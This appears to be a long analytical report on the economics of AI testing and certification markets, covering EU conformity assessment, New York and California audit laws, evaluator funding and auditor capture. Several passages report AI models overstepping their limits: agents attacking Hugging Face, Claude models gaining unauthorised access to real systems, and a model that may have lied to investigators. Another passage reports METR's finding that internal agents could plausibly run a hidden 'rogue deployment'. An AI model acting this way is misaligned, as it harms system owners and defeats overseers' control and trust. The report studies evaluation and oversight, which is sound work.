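| Product whose maker can avoid outside assessment by applying standards | Maker can assess it alone | Outside assessment |

EN 18286 probably doesn't exempt makers of biometric systems from outside assessment, because it covers the company's quality management. To assess a system without an outside body, the maker needs standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and robustness.

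For a notified body, this makes biometric work a risky investment. Suppose it spends €3 million preparing to assess such systems and then earns €1 million a year from them after running costs. If the duties start in December 2027, the body would recover its money from makers that have no alternative only if the remaining standards stayed incomplete until the end of 2030. Some makers would still pay for an outside assessment to reassure their customers, but the body can't count on that. It would lose customers once the standards committee decided, unlike the investor in the earlier laboratory example, who wanted a decision.

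The private market is also smaller than readers might expect from the Act's high-risk list, because most uses on it create no work for notified bodies, whatever happens to the standards. Police forces and border agencies are obvious buyers of biometric systems, but a public authority assesses the systems meant for them. The notified-body rules also don't apply to a general-purpose model as such, so they create little work for firms that specialise in testing frontier models.

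The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of testers could therefore become a reason not to require testing, which would leave testing firms with little reason to expand.

### Few bodies could qualify before 2027

A body can carry out the Act's assessments only after a national authority has designated it. Team-NB, whose members assess medical devices, warned in 2026 that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027 because the EU and national governments still had to adopt the necessary rules. On that timetable, none of its members would have an AI designation at the end of 2026. By comparison, the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 53 bodies designated under the medical device rules.

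Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026. In *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the law and called for a fast designation process. The companies were therefore asking the government to let them enter the market before the standards were finished.

Designation will also be narrow, because a body can assess only the categories that its codes cover. The amended Act uses separate codes for product type, biometric systems and the underlying AI technology. If the Commission later changes the list of codes, a body that has hired specialists for one category may have to seek permission again.

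The EU has tried to avoid repeating the shortage of medical device assessors. Assessors can use a single application for the AI Act and certain product laws. Bodies already notified under those product laws can also assess AI in the products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if officials have checked parts of their competence and independence. They must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028.

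Unlike the device reform, this lets established bodies start work before full designation. But the duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. If the temporary power ends after 18 months, as the introduction to the amending law indicates, it will expire about six months before makers need the assessments. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline and says late standards will make each assessment more complex.

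### A deadline that has already moved

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation gives delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

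The lack of standards would have increased demand for testing once the duties began, because more makers of biometric systems would have had to hire a notified body. But it also led legislators to postpone the duties, and by late 2026 only the postponement had affected testers.

The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Finishing the standards would have brought forward the legal duty to comply, so that confirmation could have settled both of an investor's main doubts. A technology industry association asked for fixed dates instead, and the final law uses them. If an assessor trusts those dates, it now knows when its customers must comply, even if the standards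 are late again.

A notified body has some reason not to hire early. If it had hired ten assessors for August 2026, each costing €100,000 a year, paying them until the new date would cost about €1.3 million. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so the body would have had some warning.

No such loss has come to light. Team-NB warned of future bottlenecks, not of money its members had already wasted. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs, but companies do much of their compliance work themselves, so that figure doesn't measure what assessors lost.

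Demand for assessments may also be weak at first. A system already on the market when the duties begin needs no new assessment unless its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling identical units. Makers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and delay significant redesigns.

The law's scope is changing too. The July amendments moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main assessment system and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that the reform of the device rules could take medical devices out of the AI Act as well, and in December the TÜV-Verband said the reform would mean fewer independent tests. Its members earn money from such tests, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether patients need them. But a firm training staff to assess AI in medical devices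 has to take the possibility of this change seriously, much like the renewable energy investors Fabrizio studied.

Some firms have offered AI certification before the law requires it. In September 2026, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertised TRUSTIFAI, an independent AI certification service that companies could buy immediately. Early sales can earn a firm some return on its investment, though the advertisement doesn't show how many customers the service has.

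### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City required bias audits of hiring software and set a clear method for them at almost the same time. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

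The required calculation is a simple comparison of selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 280 of 800 female applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 35%, so the "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 40, or 0.875. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

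Two auditors who apply Local Law 144's method to the same data should get the same answer, which isn't true of most tests of frontier models. But the method doesn't check whether a hiring tool identifies good workers or treats disabled and older applicants fairly. The law also sets no pass mark. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

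An auditor needed statistical skill and some knowledge of employment law, but no laboratory. Entrants included AI audit specialists such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, and older employment consultancies such as DCI Consulting, which could reuse staff who already analysed hiring data. The city required auditors to be independent of the tool and its users but didn't require them to hold a licence. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviewees also said it was very hard to get data from employers and tool makers.

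The law produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted the notice that job applicants are supposed to see.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement or outweighs the other criteria, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that its tool was exempt or had no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or didn't publish them.

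The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of the number of audits, because employers may have paid for audits they never published, and several employers can sometimes rely on one audit of the same tool. Still, about one large employer in twenty publishes a report, so the market is much smaller than one would expect from the phrase "compulsory yearly audit".

Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year of illegal use could therefore cost an employer more than $500,000, but only if the city detected it. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had received two complaints about such tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's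 staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The city's rules specified the required formula, so unsettled methods can't explain much of this. A stricter standard might have made the audits more useful, but it would not have helped auditors find customers while employers could exempt themselves. Illinois leaves companies less room to exempt themselves because its audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

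### Certificates for managing AI

Unlike New York's law, ISO/IEC 42001 is a detailed standard that no general law requires companies to follow. Certifiers have still found customers for it.

Under the standard, published in December 2023, a company must have an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and review whether its procedures work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. A certifier reads the company's documents, then checks a sample of records and interviews staff to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

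At least one firm invested in certification before the rules for certifiers were complete. Schellman, an American firm, already audited companies' information security and had accreditation for the new work. It issued the certificates that Amazon's cloud computing business announced in November 2024 and Anthropic announced in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers' competence, appeared only in July 2025. Two certificates are too few to show how large the market has become.

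Schellman's investment in ISO/IEC 42001 was fairly safe. ISO's management standards share a common structure, so an auditor who understands information security management already knows much of the procedure. If the standard had failed, Schellman could have moved its staff back to other work. Suppliers also had a reason to buy a certificate without being legally required to, since showing it to business customers may be more convenient than answering each one's questions about AI.

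A certificate provides little information about a model. The certifier doesn't have to measure whether the model can help someone attack a power station, and the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore follow a good approval procedure and still approve a dangerous model. The certificate may also cover only part of the business. Amazon's first certificate covered only four named services.

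The European standard EN 18286 also shows how investments in certification can lose some of their value. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both deal with how a company manages AI, but only EN 18286 has a citation that gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A certifier can reuse much of its training, while a customer that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly to satisfy European law may need to do more work.

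### California's official status for testers

California passed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Both laws deal mainly with who may call themselves a qualified tester.

SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements, criteria for choosing verification organisations and procedures for removing them.

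The final law also specifies less about test methods than an earlier draft did. The version legislators considered in July 2026 would have had a commission write a minimum standard for meeting state law and an advanced standard for better practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards when deciding who is qualified, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A tester could therefore gain official status without knowing whether customers will accept its tests.

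Legislators also removed the strongest reason to buy an assessment. An early version of the bill would have let developers use certification as a defence against liability when sued over an injury. A later version instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the law as passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

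The change could greatly affect demand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects to lose $20 million a year in lawsuits. If certification reduced those losses by a quarter, it would be worth $5 million a year, easily enough to pay for a $1 million audit. If certification under the weaker wording reduced them by only 2%, it would be worth $0.4 million, and the developer would need some other reason to buy it. Legislators could therefore change the value of certification without anyone improving a test. They had a good reason to remove the protection, because a careless certifier could otherwise have made it harder for injured people to win compensation.

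California's AB 1405 restricts the supply of AI audits more than it creates demand for them. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they can keep working where none exist. They must also report any important gaps in the access they received.

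Registration requires fees and paperwork but no examination. A state agency estimated that running a 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would be hard for a small firm with few clients. The final scheme differs and may cost less. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from some of AB 1405's requirements, which may give accounting firms an advantage, much as OSHA's temporary exemption helped UL.

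### Missing standards as an argument against compulsory audits

Early versions of California's 2025 laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots would have directly created demand for independent audits by requiring them, but legislators removed those requirements before the bills passed. By July 2026, the state had not enacted any law requiring AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

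The committee suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent. Its evidence was a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards and resources. The letter is some of the clearest evidence that missing standards can reduce demand, since opponents of compulsory audits cited the lack of standards as an argument against them.

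The groups that signed the letter may not have been entirely sincere in objecting to the lack of standards. They represent companies that might have to pay for audits, and the letter opposed AB 1405, the bill that would set rules for auditors. If missing standards were their only objection, we would expect them to support a reasonable attempt to fill the gap. They could also have objected to the details of this bill, so we can't tell from the letter how much the standards mattered to them.

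Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. On this view, the state is building the supply of auditors so that legislators can require audits later. New York required audits first, and auditors appeared quickly, although the required test was much easier than assessing a frontier model.

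Federal law or another state's law may give California's testers their first compulsory customers. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, and OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement. The Illinois law requires audits and gives auditors access to the material they reasonably need. If California publishes its criteria on time, a developer subject to the Illinois law could use a Californian designation as evidence that its auditor is competent.

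## Money and staff at frontier AI evaluators in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI evaluators attracted large sums in 2026, although there was no agreement on what frontier models should be tested for or what results were good enough. California had not yet decided how to designate testers, and no American law required developers to hire one. Donors funded non-profit evaluators, venture capital firms backed commercial ones, and Anthropic agreed to pay a consulting firm to evaluate its models from inside the company.

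### Donors paid mostly for people

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It plans to spend the money on studying what models can do on their own, testing the systems that developers use to monitor their models, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Donors may pay the money over several years, but the total is about five times the £11 million that the British government set aside for new assurance methods nationwide.

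METR relies on donations. AI companies give it access to models and free credits for running them, but METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

A smaller group of donors paid for work on the missing standards themselves. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. AVERI studies what audit standards should be and promotes policies that would encourage audits, but doesn't intend to do audits itself. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which wants auditors to check compliance with the standards it is writing. The shortfall is weak evidence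 of doubts among donors, because AVERI had only just launched.

AVERI's goal works out to about $460,000 per employee per year, including overheads. At that rate, METR's $71 million would pay for about 150 employees for one year, or fewer if METR spends much of it on computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, received $8.5 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*, another $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI isn't an auditor, but outside testers use the same kinds of skills. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, also began with donor money. It received about $1.5 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's name at the time.

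Governments had also begun funding AI testing before 2025. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes have tested Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

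The European Union has added expertise without building a laboratory. In June 2026 it established a panel of 60 independent experts who can warn the Commission about a dangerous general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A warning allows the Commission to use its investigative powers.

### Venture capital for tools and commercial testing

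A developer that buys an evaluation tool for its own use only has to find the results useful, so a company can sell such tools without an agreed standard. In May 2025 LMArena announced $100 million from venture investors. Visitors to its website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and LMArena ranks the models by these votes. The company sells evaluations to developers who want to know how well people will like a model.

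LMArena's ranking is worth more when more people take it seriously, because developers like to advertise a high position. The company gains from a network effect like the one Katz and Shapiro described, although no standards body has endorsed its method. Its investors were betting on a single evaluation method that already had users.

Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out or resist cyberattacks, is closer to a third-party tester. Frontier developers are among its customers. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Commercial investors were evidently willing to fund testing of frontier models before standards existed, at least in cybersecurity. Testers in that field can often see whether an attack worked, and their engineers would have plenty of other work if demand for AI testing fell.

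Established firms are harder to count because AI testing is a small part of what they do. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), the company's head of AI says that many evaluations concentrate on performance and omit things like how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. Curi adds that some current evaluations grew out of marketing. Money for testing tools can therefore grow quickly without paying for the tests that matter most to the public.

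### What the $1 billion each would cover

The largest sum came from Anthropic and Accenture, the consulting firm that will evaluate it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators at Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and look for signs that models behave in ways their developers did not intend.

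Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff, while most outside testers have far less access.

Anthropic said that it and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described the companies as committing the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording because a company can lower its expectations without breaking a promise.

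The sum is planned spending on building capacity, not the price of a contract. It could cover salaries, training, software, secure offices and computing power. It could also include credits for Anthropic's models, which cost Anthropic less than their list price to supply.

Adding the two figures may also count some money twice. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. If Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion and Accenture used it to hire evaluators, each company could say it had invested $1 billion, but only $1 billion in total would have gone into testing.

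Even $1 billion would be a lot of money for this field. Over five years, it comes to $200 million a year, enough to employ about 430 people at AVERI's budget per employee, or about 215 if half went to computing power. The yearly sum is twenty times the $10 million that ten developers would spend if each bought a $1 million audit.

Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so its shareholders don't seem to have thought the plan was a waste of money. But they may have cared more about the firm's wider business with Anthropic, which already includes the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

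Accenture also takes less risk than a new testing firm would. It has a paying customer from the start, and it can move its AI specialists to other consulting work if embedded evaluation fails. Early revenue and a better fallback were also reasons to build the laboratory for test method A without waiting.

The two companies went ahead even though Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations but doesn't settle how an outsider with an employee's access should work.

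### Why demand rose in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

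These incidents gave developers a reason to show that outsiders were checking their work, but also exposed weaknesses in third-party testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's three incidents happened in an outside evaluator's test environment, where a setup error let the models reach the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access in its test.

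METR's fundraising had begun about five months before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the incidents probably don't explain all of its $71 million. They better explain what developers did next. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed evaluators in the company. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and proposed a voluntary reporting system that would use third-party auditors for complex cases. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the state of the science.

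The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and Curi describes evaluators competing to be chosen for the job. One official complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

On 29 September the White House unveiled an industry accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

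The September text gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
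| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying |

The timetable doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or the qualifications an auditor needs, and it sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Anthropic's own account of the pledge is broader still, because it refers to "auditors or evaluators", and an evaluator doesn't have to check the company against any criteria.

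The companies will also write their own "minimum internal standards", which are due a month after they hire their auditors. An auditor may therefore start work before it has anything definite to check, and may then check each company only against that company's own rules.

The companies agreed to these dates less than a month before the auditor deadline. That leaves enough time to sign a contract with METR or a large consulting firm, but not to build a laboratory or train a team, so the accord will probably bring more work to existing testers before it brings in new ones. It also gives investors little security, because any of the six companies can stop buying audits without breaking a law.

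### The cost of one inquiry

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face provides a rare figure for the cost of a large investigation. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

That is about $67,000 a day, or nearly $6 for each message. At the same daily rate, the two days originally planned would have cost about $133,000. An evaluator that had agreed to a fixed fee based on the original plan would have lost a lot of money.

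METR used computing power to make up for a lack of people and time. Human readers might not have been much cheaper. Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 146 working days. That would cost roughly $290,000 at AVERI's budget per employee, and a team of ten would need three weeks. The agents' other records would take longer still.

The result was less reliable than a careful human reading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. Using another company's model might have avoided this problem, but someone else would have had to pay for the credits, and OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to process its records.

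The $400,000 covers only computing, yet it falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels. It is more than 5% of the money AVERI had raised by January. An evaluator that ran one such inquiry a month would need $4.8 million of credits a year. A settled test method might avoid some wasted work, but small testers would still need a developer, a rich donor or a client to cover their computing costs.

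### Access could disappear or come with conditions

In 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with unpublished information about how those companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR could not have reached that conclusion with access only to public chatbots.

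In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received equipment and office space at Anthropic. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

Anthropic used that right extensively in a METR report published three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

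METR's November report partly fits the explanation that poor access limits testing. The evaluators had seen the evidence and could form a judgement, but readers could check much less of it, and more money for METR wouldn't have changed that.

Developers can also withdraw access altogether. After the summer incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of models it hadn't yet released. Even an evaluator with a full team and a finished test set could not run those evaluations until Anthropic lifted the pause.

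When it did, Anthropic asked evaluators who test such models with weakened cyber safeguards to accept new conditions:

- Run tests in an isolated environment, with no internet access unless the test needs it.
- Before testing, have the model try to escape from that environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- Confirm that each task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task may look for another way to finish it.
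- State clearly which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model continuously, and stop the test if it goes beyond those limits.

These precautions are sensible, but a small evaluator may struggle to pay for them. They also show how a developer can supply its own standard when none has been agreed. Anthropic's *Wellbeing research grants* does something similar. It pays outsiders to create evaluations of users' wellbeing and gives them the company's guidance on what makes an evaluation rigorous.

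Private rules let testing continue, but they could become expensive if every developer writes different ones. If adapting a test environment to one developer's rules cost $300,000, a figure invented for illustration, an evaluator working for all six signatories of the accord would spend $1.8 million. A common standard might reduce that to $300,000. The difference would matter little to a donor-funded group with two clients, but more to a commercial firm that hoped to sell the same test to many developers.

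Before these events, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gave examples of what the growth of METR's auditing work would depend on, including whether governments require access, whether companies want to work with METR and whether it can hire the right people. An agreed test standard isn't among the examples. However, the list covers only one organisation, whose staff prefer to develop new methods. A firm that wanted to sell routine audits might have put standards near the top.

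European rules may make testers' access to models less dependent on developers' goodwill. Kahn notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" are to give outside evaluators free access for testing. A voluntary arrangement with Anthropic leaves a tester much less certain of access to the next model.

### Evaluators compete with developers for staff

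Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising post, that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was the central constraint on METR's work. METR needs people who understand how developers train their models, and the developers want to hire them too. Barnes added that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because AI companies offered so much money.

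The staff shortage is therefore partly due to a lack of money. The $71 million should help METR make better job offers, and at least one Anthropic employee moved there in 2026. But a large donation can't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. If METR hires someone from another evaluator, total testing capacity stays the same.

Two short projects suggest how valuable each skilled person can be. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did similar work at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both projects needed the developer's permission and somebody who knew where to look, but not a special laboratory.

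Brundage told Kahn that evaluators could build teams from people with different backgrounds, such as an accountant, a security tester and a researcher from an AI safety group. Accenture may be able to do this more easily than a small non-profit. If it hires and trains new people rather than recruiting METR's staff, its plan will be a useful test of how far money can increase the supply of evaluators.

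Besides access and staff, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief. An embedded team may learn a great deal about one company, but another team may be unable to reproduce its findings or compare them with those from a competitor.

### Which kinds of capacity attracted money

The table groups the main investments by who paid and estimates how much value each would keep if testing standards changed.

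| Who paid | Main examples | What the money buys | Value if standards change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR, about $71 million; Epoch AI, $22.7 million | Researchers, software and computing power | Mostly kept |
| Donors | AVERI, $7.5 million | Research on audit standards and policy | Depends on whether others adopt its ideas |
| A developer and its evaluator | Anthropic and Accenture, expecting at least $1 billion each | Embedded evaluators and the means to train and support them | Skills kept; arrangements specific to Anthropic may not be |
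| Venture funds | Irregular, $80 million | Commercial security testing | Mostly kept |
| Venture funds | LMArena, $100 million | A ranking method and its user base | Kept while developers find the ranking useful |

These investments show that some funders will support AI testing before standards are settled. This includes commercial testing, since Irregular's investors and Accenture both expect to make money.

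The evidence better supports the narrower claim that missing standards hold back specialised facilities and routine commercial audits. Most of the money went to people and general tools, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. None of the large sums was for an accredited laboratory built to run one official test.

But there are possible reasons besides missing standards. Frontier testing may not need many specialised buildings, because evaluators can rent computing power and often have to work on a developer's premises. There are also few customers, and almost all of them buy voluntarily. LMArena is a partial exception, since its investors backed a particular method. They didn't need a committee to choose it because developers were already paying attention to the results.

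The timing of the Accenture deal is stronger evidence. Between July and September 2026, the incidents increased developers' need for outside scrutiny and Anthropic offered much deeper access, while standards for testing frontier models barely changed. The largest investment in the field followed within weeks, so unsettled standards can't have been the main obstacle to that deal. Demand and access both increased over the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

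Published announcements also leave out the firms that decided not to invest. A small company without METR's donors or Accenture's other business might look at six customers, all buying voluntarily and each with its own security rules, and decide to wait. A common standard would reduce the cost of serving them but wouldn't require any of them to buy.

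## Who pays the tester and who vouches for it

The money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest should pay for more tests, but outsiders may not be able to trust the results. A tester whose income depends on a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. Economists have explained how this leniency can arise, and two groups of researchers have measured it in pollution audits and car inspections.

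### Why careful testing may not pay

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that a market can lose its best products when buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars, but the argument also applies to audits. Suppose a careful audit costs a tester $0.9 million and a lax one costs $0.3 million. Customers would pay $1.2 million for an audit they knew to be careful and $0.4 million for one they knew to be lax. If half of the testers are careful and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average, $0.8 million. Careful testers then lose money on every audit, so they leave or cut corners. Customers come to expect only lax audits and pay $0.4 million.

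Investment suffers for the same reason. A tester can't recover the cost of better staff or tools if customers don't notice the improvement. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Akerlof's remedies included guarantees, brand names and licences, which help buyers recognise quality before they pay.

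*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows how even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and only the makers know which are good. There is one certifier, and buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier can approve every product and charge just under $50. Certified products then sell for $50, their average value, and even the maker of a $100 product pays the fee because it would otherwise earn nothing. The certifier collects almost all the money from sales without helping buyers learn which products are good.

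In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can solve the problem, because a rival can attract the makers of good products by revealing more. But the model assumes that certifiers do what they promise. If they can secretly relax their tests, they may compete by being lenient instead.

The maker's freedom to choose its certifier also matters. Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006) predicts that the owner of a technology will go to the friendliest certifier whose approval still persuades users. If users already think well of a product, its owner can use a friendly certifier, but the owner of a doubtful product needs a tougher one. This limits the harm from shopping for a certifier, but only if users know how tough each one is, and few customers of an AI developer could say which evaluators are strict.

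### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits since the 1990s. The state set limits on pollutants and certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment involving 473 factories, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

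1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory no longer paid them directly.
3. Independent technicians went back to some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke. According to independent measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which poor equipment is unlikely to explain.

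Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, which is modest relative to the normal differences between factories. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters.

This experiment is the strongest evidence available on how to pay testers, because the random choice of factories rules out most other explanations. But the researchers tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than factories usually paid, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors having enough money to do the work properly.

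Gujarat already had much of what AI testing lacks: numerical pollution limits, auditors who knew how to measure smoke, and state rules on who was qualified to audit. Auditors still filed false reports while factories could choose and pay them.

*What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by the same researchers, found that a few auditors did accurate work under the old system and apparently charged more for it, although the estimates were imprecise. Some customers will evidently pay for a trustworthy auditor, but Gujarat had too few such customers to keep audits honest across the market.

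### Emissions tests in New York

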